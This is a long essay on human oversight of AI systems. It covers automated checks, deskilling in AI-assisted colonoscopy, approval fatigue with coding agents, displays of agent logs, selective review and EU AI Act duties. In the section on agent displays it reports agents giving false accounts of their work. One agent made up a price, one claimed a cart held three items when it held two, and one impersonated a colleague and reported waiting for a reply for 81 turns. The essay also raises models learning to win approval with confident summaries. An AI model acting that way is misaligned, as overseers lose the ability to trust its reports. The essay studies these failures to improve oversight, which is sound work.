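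A reliable check also means that people don't have to read failed attempts. Suppose an AI system answers 4,000 problems and gets 400 right. A check that accepts all the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones will pass 436 answers, of which 36 (8%) are wrong. If it accepts 20% of the wrong ones, it will pass 1,120 answers, of which 720 (64%) are wrong. Organisations that generate many attempts and rely on hurried reviewers could therefore end up with mostly wrong answers, even if the reviewers catch four errors in five. Expert review is also inconsistent. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

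| Check | What a pass shows | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The code follows the rules of the language | Whether the program does anything useful |
| Test suite | The program gave the expected results in the tests | Whether the tests cover what users need and expect the right results |
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement says what its author meant, is new and matters |
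| Expert review | The reviewers think the work is good | Whether they had the time and knowledge to judge it |

With a good check, people don't need to understand nearly as much about how each line of code or step of a proof works, but they need to understand the specification better because it now defines what counts as correct. Bun had an advantage because its tests existed before the rewrite. If an AI system writes both a new program and its tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both, and every test will still pass. Someone then has to compare the tests with what users need, which requires knowledge of the users as well as the code.

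People also have to notice when work passes a check without serving the check's purpose. Sumner was well placed to do this because he had written the first version of Bun by hand, before language models could help. An engineer who had only supervised AI might have taken the falling number of compiler errors as a sign of real progress.

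## Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Bainbridge warned that people lose hands-on skills like Sumner's when they mostly watch a machine. Direct evidence of this among doctors who use AI is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found only one study that provides it, on colonoscopy in Poland. After experienced doctors there began using AI on some days, they found fewer precancerous growths on days without it than they had before. It is uncertain whether AI caused the decline.

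### The Polish study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and searches the lining for growths called polyps. Adenomas are polyps that can turn into cancer, so doctors remove them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cases of bowel cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the system switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The 19 doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues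 compared colonoscopies from about three months before the system was introduced with colonoscopies from about three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 with the system in place.

| | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, on dates without AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, on dates with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

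The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patient differences such as age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89). For a group that started at 28.4%, this means a rate of about 21.5% (roughly 17% to 26%).

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when they had AI. In a letter to the journal, the gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov took this to mean that doctors wait for the AI's markings instead of searching systematically.

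Lack of practice is a less likely explanation, because the doctors still performed 648 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. If AI caused the fall, it probably changed how they searched. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raised the same possibility in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. He doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could truly lose a skill in three months.

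### Other explanations for the fall

Nobody randomly assigned doctors to start using AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have lowered the rate. For example, the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists.

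Busier doctors may have hurried. Inspection times would have shown this, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on them. Some evidence from Montreal counts against tiredness alone as the explanation. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, a conference abstract covering 1,700 colonoscopies, reports that unaided detection was 39.4% in a doctor's first three procedures of the day and 40.9% in later ones. Detection with AI dropped from 49.9% to 39.9%. However, the abstract compares procedures within a day, so it doesn't measure the effect of a busy winter.

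The patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The second group included more men, who have more adenomas, but it was slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The adjustment accounts for both differences. It accounts less well for patients' reasons for having a colonoscopy, because the reason was unknown for 37% of them.

If the only change had been that doctors searched less well alone, their detection rate on dates with AI should have been at least the 28.4% they achieved before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found AI raises detection by about 8 points, which would have brought the rate to about 36%. The actual rate was 25.3%, although its shortfall from 28.4% could be due to chance. Either the doctors had become less attentive even with AI, or something unrelated to AI had lowered detection on all dates. In the second case, deskilling explains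 only part of the 6-point fall, or none of it.

Budzyń and colleagues infer from the same numbers that trials of AI in colonoscopy may exaggerate how much AI helps. In most of these trials, the doctors in the comparison group also use AI with other patients, which may make them worse without it. That would explain why many observational studies find no benefit, but it assumes the deskilling that the Polish data leave in doubt. In their reply to the published letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as a way to generate hypotheses.

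### What later studies found

Two other studies measured unaided detection after doctors had used AI, and neither found a decline.

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced | 53, no novices |
| When they worked unaided | On other dates, while still using AI | After the AI had been removed | In other rooms, while still using AI |
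| Period | About six months | Up to several years | Three years |
| Finding must include | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm | An adenoma |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No clear change | No decline |

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed the Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI use and 27.2% after. The confidence interval allows for a fall to about 23% or a rise to about 31%, so a moderate loss is possible, but one as large as in Poland is unlikely.

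Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors no longer used AI when they were tested, whereas the Polish doctors still alternated between working with and without it. A bad habit might fade once the AI is gone, so both results could be right. The choice of measure could matter too. The Norwegian study excluded polyps under 5 mm, and in Poland the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy stayed the same. If doctors had mainly stopped noticing the smallest growths, the Norwegian study would have missed the decline.

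The Japanese study is closer to the Polish one, because the doctors used AI in some rooms and not in others. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies and found that doctors who had started with high detection rates got better even without AI. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide some harm from AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the result reassuring but notes that the study was done at a single centre by a team that included developers of the AI system.

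The detection rate may not measure what matters most. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors in the Japanese study had found more invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suggested that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura gave the numbers as 31 without AI and 16 with it, and argued that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the study had not measured. The cancers averaged 2 cm across, and a doctor is unlikely to need AI to see something that large. Okumura's explanation seems more plausible, but it would take a randomised trial to settle the question.

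### Better results with weaker skills

Even if AI weakens doctors' unaided skill, patients may be better off. The strongest evidence that AI can improve screening comes from breast cancer. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI highlighted suspicious areas and scored each woman's images from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

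Radiologists still read every image, but the AI selected which ones got a second reading, which cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports that they found 29% more cancers without raising more false alarms.

Screening can find more cancers without being better, since some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) defines as breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening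 Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The rate with AI was 12% lower, but with some 53,000 women in each group, the difference was only about 11 cases and could easily be due to chance. The trial's firm conclusion is that AI-supported screening was no worse by this measure and required much less reading of mammograms.

MASAI did not test how well the radiologists read mammograms without AI afterwards. They could have become worse at this while the programme's results improved, and the published outcomes would not show it.

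The benefit to patients is less certain for colonoscopy. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection* describes a US analysis in which 0.11% of patients in the AI era developed bowel cancer 6 to 36 months after a colonoscopy, compared with 0.21% in the earlier period. But much besides AI may have changed between the two periods. No randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*.

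An invented example shows why a hospital should measure results with and without AI separately. Suppose its doctors used to find adenomas in 28% of patients. They now find them in 33% with AI and 22% without, and the AI works 95% of the time. The overall rate is then

0.95 × 33% + 0.05 × 22% ≈ 32.5%

Patients are better off on average, but when the AI fails, they get worse care than they did before the hospital bought it. A manager who sees only the 32.5% has no reason to worry about this. That drop in care would matter a great deal if a cyberattack disabled the system for three months.

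### Losing a skill, never learning it and not using it

A doctor may do badly without AI for several reasons. They may have lost an ability they once had, which is called deskilling. A trainee who has always had AI may never have learned to search without it. A doctor may also still have the ability but not use it, because they expect the AI to point things out.

Unused skill explains the Polish result better than lost skill does, since the doctors had decades of experience and kept working without AI on many days. Aviation provides a clearer example of unused skill. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when automation misled them. They did not cross-check their instruments, although they knew how and had the information to catch the mistake in front of them.

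The evidence on trainees is mixed. The inexperienced doctors in Norway found polyps in 31.9% of colonoscopies before they had AI, 39.5% with it, and 36.3% after it was removed. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the final rate was no better or worse than the first. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees taught with AI later did better on measures of quality, but it included only six doctors. An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the trainee has to work without it. Developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned less about a new software library when they had AI, but the Norwegian doctors were not complete beginners, since each had performed at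 least 100 colonoscopies before the study.

Never having learned the skill is the most serious problem for reviewers who have to take over when an AI system fails. Those who have only stopped using the skill can start again once they know the system is down, and those who have lost it may recover it with practice. Those who never learned it need full training, and in a few decades there may be nobody left to provide it.

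While the AI is running, reviewers are in more danger of not using their skill than of losing it, because they have no signal for when to search for themselves. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors who look only for the AI's markings will miss the growths it does not mark. A reviewer of an AI-written report makes the same mistake by checking every statement in it and never asking what it leaves out.

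### Ways to preserve skill

The most common proposal is regular practice without AI. In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who hand part of a task to AI can usefully turn their attention elsewhere, as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or misleading. They recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off.

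The Polish study gives some reason to doubt this remedy, because the centres already had frequent days without AI, and detection fell on those days. If AI caused the fall, switching it off now and then was not enough to prevent it. A longer unbroken period without AI might work better, since the Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss after the AI was removed, but nobody has compared the two schedules.

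Evidence from aviation supports the claim that automation weakens skills more than the claim that unaided practice preserves them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann to show that too much automation weakens pilots' manual skills. The World Economic Forum article says that pilots must regularly fly without autopilot and recommends similar practice for office workers. But while a pilot who flies badly by hand can see the aircraft drift off course, a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually finds out years later, if ever, and can repeat the same mistake in every practice session. People who practice unaided in medicine or office work therefore probably need someone to tell them what they missed.

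Practising without AI on real patients also means missing more adenomas. In the invented hospital, doctors would find adenomas in 11 fewer patients for every 100 colonoscopies done this way. Recorded colonoscopies in which experts have already located the growths let doctors practise and get feedback without this risk to patients.

Rotation is better suited to protecting attention than skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it for that purpose, with separate measures to preserve people's skills in their field. The Montreal figures suggest that shorter runs of AI-assisted work might help, since the advantage of AI had disappeared by a doctor's fourth procedure of the day. But rotation maintains a skill only if the other job uses it. A doctor who moves from AI-assisted colonoscopy to paperwork gets a rest from the alerts but doesn't practice searching for polyps.

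Testing people without AI can show who has lost a skill or never learned it. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track performance with and without AI as separate indicators. This works better for a whole department than for one doctor, because of the number of procedures required. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before and as many from after, and few doctors perform that many in a reasonable time. Testing one doctor on a set of recordings with known answers could give a useful result in an afternoon.

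However, people who know they are being tested try harder, so a good score shows what they can do rather than what they usually do. To find out whether people use the skills they have, an organisation has to look at their ordinary work. For example, an aid agency could have its evaluators screen 50 documents by hand every few months, before they see which ones the model kept, and then discuss each disagreement. The evaluators would get practice with feedback, and the agency would learn what the model misses and what its staff miss.

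## Studies of how to design oversight people can carry out

Even reviewers who keep their skills need time to use them. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and checking every step properly might take a person as long as doing the task alone. Many agents therefore ask the user for approval only before steps that could do damage, such as running a command or changing a file. A developer may still face dozens or hundreds of these requests a day.

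### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue among users of the company's coding agent, which used to ask for approval by default before running commands or modifying files. Most requests are harmless, so users get into the habit of clicking "approve".

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful user would also approve 97% if 97% of the requests were safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely, but they also reject safe plans when they prefer a different approach.

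Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Auto mode, an automated check that blocks actions it classifies as risky, stopped 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers refused six that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%.

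Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It did not report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the experiment. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Those who reached 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the start, so fatigue may explain only part of the fall. But a catch rate of 17% is poor even for people who aren't tired.

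Some users remove the approval step. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let commands run without asking, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. More experienced users skip approvals more often, according to an earlier Anthropic study cited in *The human in the loop illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions.

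Experienced users may be moving from in the loop to on the loop, rather than giving up oversight. An unofficial jc-aiwiki summary of the same study says they also interrupt the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. These figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments. Users who had a bad experience may also have quit long before their 750th session.

### Whether overseeing AI weakens the overseer

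Approval fatigue can set in within an hour, and a break might cure it. Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", because extended use of AI weakens the abilities oversight depends on, including critical judgement and knowledge of the field.

Much of the evidence they cite concerns shortcuts. In one study, experienced developers supervising coding agents assumed that the agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Another found that people prefer and trust models that flatter them. These studies suggest that people often oversee AI badly, but people who take shortcuts may still be able to check the work properly.

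Other evidence is about people's abilities, but not their ability to oversee agents. One early study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it is unclear what that means for their judgement. The Polish colonoscopy study is more relevant, though AI may not have caused the decline it found.

The conclusion therefore goes further than the evidence. A good test would measure how many errors people catch before and after months of supervising agents, and compare them with similar people who did the work themselves. None of the studies Mitchell and colleagues describe does this.

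Mitchell and colleagues also propose that weak oversight could make agents harder to oversee. AI companies often use people's approval as a sign of quality when they train their models. A tired user tends to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If the company rewards the model for that approval, the model will produce more such summaries, and users will have even less reason to look closely. They present this as a risk, not as something researchers have observed.

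They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as users learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, often faster than anyone can follow. This shows that adapting will be harder, but not that people will fail. The higher interruption rate among experienced users is weak evidence that some have already adapted.

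The dispute affects which remedies are worthwhile. Approval fatigue alone justifies giving people breaks and fewer requests. Regular practice without AI is a greater burden, and how much of it people need depends on whether their abilities really fade.

### Showing people what an agent did

A better display might help people find errors without reading every step. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and shows users a log of its actions, with summaries and screenshots.

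In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. Another participant, who was ordering a pizza, read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart contained two.

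The second study compared three ways of summarising the log. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked each claim to a screenshot, and a specification listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan to look up ticket prices still gives a wrong total if the agent makes up one of the prices.

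For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the full log and linked the two. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the standard display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
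| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts, calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report, show that people caught 54% of errors both with and without the new display. They also show that accuracy rose slightly only because people rejected two fewer correct answers. People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds faster with the new display, although with so few participants this could be due to chance.

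The rise in confidence among people who missed an error is more worrying, because a confident reviewer is less likely to ask a colleague. The green check marks beside each requirement may have caused it. The researchers added these by hand from the agent's own account, so even a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a check mark. The display made the agent's account easier to read but gave people no separate evidence that it was true.

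Evidence that contradicts an agent's report often exists. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Anyone who checked the message's recipient could have seen why no reply came.

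Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. A tool that pointed out such contradictions could save a reviewer from reading the whole log, but the researchers did not test one with people. A language model did the analysis, which covered only failed runs. Successful runs may also contain many apparent contradictions, and a tool that flagged all of them would bring back approval fatigue.

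### Variety, feedback and authority

Oversight depends on the reviewer's motivation as well as on the display. In the 2025 workshops where 12 experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades, Faas and colleagues also asked what would make such work bearable and had the participants design interfaces on paper. Participants preferred tasks with a purpose, such as settling borderline grades or looking for points the AI had awarded unjustly, over checking every test. They wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI reached its grades, make a contribution that mattered, and have contact with other reviewers.

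Faas and colleagues relate these wishes to research on work design, or how a job's content and organisation affect the people who do it. Variety matters because attention drifts during repetitive work. Reviewers also need feedback, because they cannot learn what to look for if they never hear about the errors they missed. Authority over how they do the work, and over what happens as a result, gives them a reason to look closely. This account is plausible, but the workshops did not test whether the participants' designs would help anyone catch more errors.

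A later field study put some of these ideas into practice. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors for three months at a German university where 159 students used an AI assistant for statistics exercises. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote down how the assistant should have behaved. The lecturer applied none of these comments for the first two months because the lecturer wanted to judge their quality first.

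The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted it had any effect. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". In week nine the researchers made six changes, which the tutors used for about three weeks.

| Change | What it did | How tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let them choose conversations by features such as length | Valued the choice and found the work less monotonous |
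| Peer sharing | Let them show a conversation to other tutors | Felt more like a community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave them comments on their reviews | Wanted comments more often |
| Revised assistant | Applied their earlier comments to the assistant's instructions | Saw more purpose in the work, but wanted continuous changes |
| Student messages | Let them write to a student directly | Could address specific problems, but students could not reply |
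| Save for later | Let them set a conversation aside | Said little about it; one used it to get advice from colleagues |

The effect on accuracy is unknown because the study did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught. The effect on motivation was mixed. Seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes, and the eighth reported no difference. But all except one rated their connection to other people the same or lower, even though they had praised peer sharing. They found the effort manageable throughout but somewhat harder to tolerate by the end, perhaps because exams were approaching. With eight tutors and no comparison group, the study provides stronger evidence of what bothered people than of what works.

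It also uncovered a problem that no interface could solve. Nobody had told the tutors exactly how the assistant should behave, so their comments contradicted each other. One tutor objected to something in one conversation and to its opposite in another. If one tutor thinks a hint gives away too much and another thinks it gives too little, neither has caught or missed an error until the lecturer decides how much help a hint should give, and until then a catch rate is meaningless.

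### Sending only some cases to people

The tutors chose which conversations to read, so they could skip most of them. In selective review, a system makes that choice. It accepts some outputs automatically and sends the rest to a person, usually the ones the AI is least confident in. Claude Code's auto mode is a variant for agents, in which an automated check handles most actions. After the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

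Selective review works well if the AI's errors are concentrated where its confidence is low. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) gives a favourable example. The model gave 1,218 answers, of which 89 (7.3%) were wrong. Among the 80% in which it was most confident, only 2.6% were wrong. The other 243 answers therefore contained about 64 of the errors, compared with about 18 expected in a random fifth. In the study, a larger model handled these answers, but an organisation could send them to people instead.

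Selecting answers this way also makes it easier for a reviewer to do more good than harm. About 26% of the doubtful answers were wrong. A reviewer who spoils 1% of the correct answers would need to catch only about 3% of the errors in this group for review to help, compared with 38% among the confident answers. Reviewers may also stay more alert when one answer in four is wrong.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses selective review to decide whether an organisation can rely on an agent. Its example is a clinical audit with 750 cases and 16 agent systems. Each agent reads a patient's record and answers a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It also states how confident it is, and a policy based on that confidence determines which answers go to a clinician.

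READY looks for the policy that needs the least human review to reach a chosen reliability, then tests it on new cases, since a cut-off tuned to one set of cases may do worse on another. In the audit, GPT-5.4 alone was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 alone 72.5%. To reach 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, so clinicians would review 96 more cases per 1,000 with GPT-5.4.

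An invented example shows how this can happen. Two systems each answer 1,000 questions and get 270 wrong, so both are 73% accurate. Raising accuracy to 76% requires correcting 30 answers. A reviewer corrects half of the wrong answers they see and never makes a correct one wrong, so they need to see 60 wrong answers.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 270 | 270 |
| Share wrong among the least confident answers | 30% | 60% |
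| Answers a person must review | 200 | 100 |
| Errors corrected | 30 | 30 |
| Accuracy after review | 76% | 76% |

System A's confidence is almost as high for wrong answers as for right ones, so using it to choose which cases to review is little better than choosing at random. System B's confidence is a much better guide. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would give both systems the same score, although System A takes twice as much work to review.

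The shares of cases sent for review in the clinical audit are surprisingly high. If clinicians were always right, reviewing a random 12% or 13% of cases would bring either system to 76% on average. Chatrath and colleagues modelled the human review instead of using clinicians, so the shares depend partly on how good they assumed reviewers to be. The system must also be shown to meet the target on new cases, which requires a safety margin. The agents may also have been confident in many of their wrong answers.

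The main weakness of selective review is that it misses errors the AI makes with high confidence. In the example, 240 answers are still wrong after review, and no person has seen 210 of them. An organisation also needs to check a random sample of the answers it accepts automatically, much as an aid evaluator must sample the documents that a model excluded. Without that sample, it will not notice if the AI starts making a new kind of error with high confidence.

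*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes that organisations rank AI outputs for review by how likely each is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, whether a reviewer could fix it, and how long the check would take. A 5% chance of a wrong drug dose, for example, may matter more than a 30% chance of a misspelt name. On the paper's benchmark, when reviewers could check 20% of outputs, this ranking and a ranking by risk alone performed nearly the same on exposure to wrong answers. The proposed ranking did better on another measure, but that measure depended on assumptions about which types of error reviewers can act on. The principle is sensible, but its benefit in a real office is unproven.

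### What reviewers need

These studies support some practical requirements, but few of them show that meeting a requirement makes people catch more errors.

| Requirement | What an organisation can do | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Limit the number of decisions and set aside hours for them | Partly tested; more time alone did not fix the problem |
| Independent evidence | Show reviewers the original source or the actual result, as well as the AI's account | Proposed, with indirect support |
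| Authority | Let reviewers stop the work, change it or send it back | Proposed |
| Feedback | Tell reviewers which errors they missed | Tutors wanted more feedback; effect on accuracy untested |
| Planted errors | Insert known errors and count how many reviewers catch | Tested as a way to measure the catch rate, but not to improve it |

Reviewers need enough time for the number of cases they check. If a fair check of one grade takes two minutes, a reviewer with 20 minutes and 82 grades should check ten of them instead of glancing at all 82. Reviewers also need a useful way to spend that time. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment spent about 20 minutes on each question and still accepted many wrong answers.

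Independent evidence lets people check an agent's work. For the pizza order, that evidence would have been the shopping cart, and for the aquarium passes, the official price list. A second summary by the same agent would not count, because it could repeat the mistake.

**Authority** includes being able to propose changes as well as stop the work. When Magentic-UI's agent asked for approval, some users wanted to suggest an alternative, not just accept or reject its proposal. Gaube and colleagues list time, resources and clear responsibilities among the conditions an organisation has to provide. Mitchell and colleagues say that a reviewer should not benefit from approving the work, and that managers should drop output targets that penalise careful checking. A reviewer who misses a sales target whenever they stop a faulty report has formal authority but is penalised for using it.

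**Feedback and planted errors** can work together. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that reviewers who miss them should take a break, change tasks or get more training. Airports already test screeners in a similar way by inserting images of fake weapons into luggage X-rays. Managers can also watch for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. Reviewers may be checking less carefully or may just have become faster with practice, and managers can use planted errors to find out which.

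Measuring one person's catch rate takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20 errors, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. With 60 out of 100, it runs from about 50% to 70%. A team can pool its results to get an estimate sooner. It should also include outputs it knows are correct, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

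Somebody has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that reviewers miss before the work goes out. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the results can also become a form of workplace surveillance. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may learn to spot the planted errors rather than the real ones. The planted errors therefore need to resemble the ones the AI makes, including omissions. An aid agency that plants only false figures will not find out whether its evaluators would notice that a report leaves out the farmers at the far end of the canal.

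## Legal duties of human oversight and who answers for failures

From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require some organisations to give the people who oversee their AI systems the training, authority and support for the job, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Much of the work people now do with AI, such as drafting reports, probably falls outside this requirement. Separate laws restrict decisions that a computer makes about people on its own, which gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who merely approves the computer's decisions, to avoid these restrictions.

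### What providers must do

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under existing EU law, as many medical devices do. Software that marks polyps during a colonoscopy is probably a medical device of this kind. A system can also be high-risk because its intended use appears in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as recruitment, credit, education, policing and migration. Software that grades students falls under Annex III.

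Most of the oversight duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. They can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for its users to carry out, or do both. They must also enable the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

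- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, for instance with a stop button.

This list covers much of what Sterz and colleagues think an effective overseer needs. Being able to reverse an output or stop the system is causal power, and understanding the system's limits is part of epistemic access. But nothing on the list concerns the overseer's intentions, such as whether a deadline gives them a reason to approve.

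The duty on automation bias is also modest. A provider might meet it with a paragraph in the manual, although participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiments still deferred to an AI system after being warned that it was sometimes wrong. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe responsibility for reducing the bias as divided asymmetrically between providers and the organisations that use their systems. Although the provider writes the warning, the employer decides how much time the reviewer has.

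The strictest rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have verified it separately. If each wrongly confirms 30% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm 9%. If the same resemblance fools both, they could confirm close to 30%. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate, although a false match in these areas could lead to an arrest.

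### What deployers must do

Under the Act, an organisation that uses a system is a deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, and report the problem. They must also tell people when they use a listed system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

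Deployers must keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months. These logs could help investigators reconstruct what happened. Cooke could not fully do so in Birmingham after an officer disposed of his notes.

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that naming someone on an organisation chart is not enough to show compliance. Yet neither article requires the deployer to measure how many errors its overseers catch. Laux, speaking on the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast, described how an organisation could hand an overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors and tick a box. To find out whether the instructions worked, it would have to test the overseer afterwards, which he acknowledged is slow and costly.

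### The new timetable

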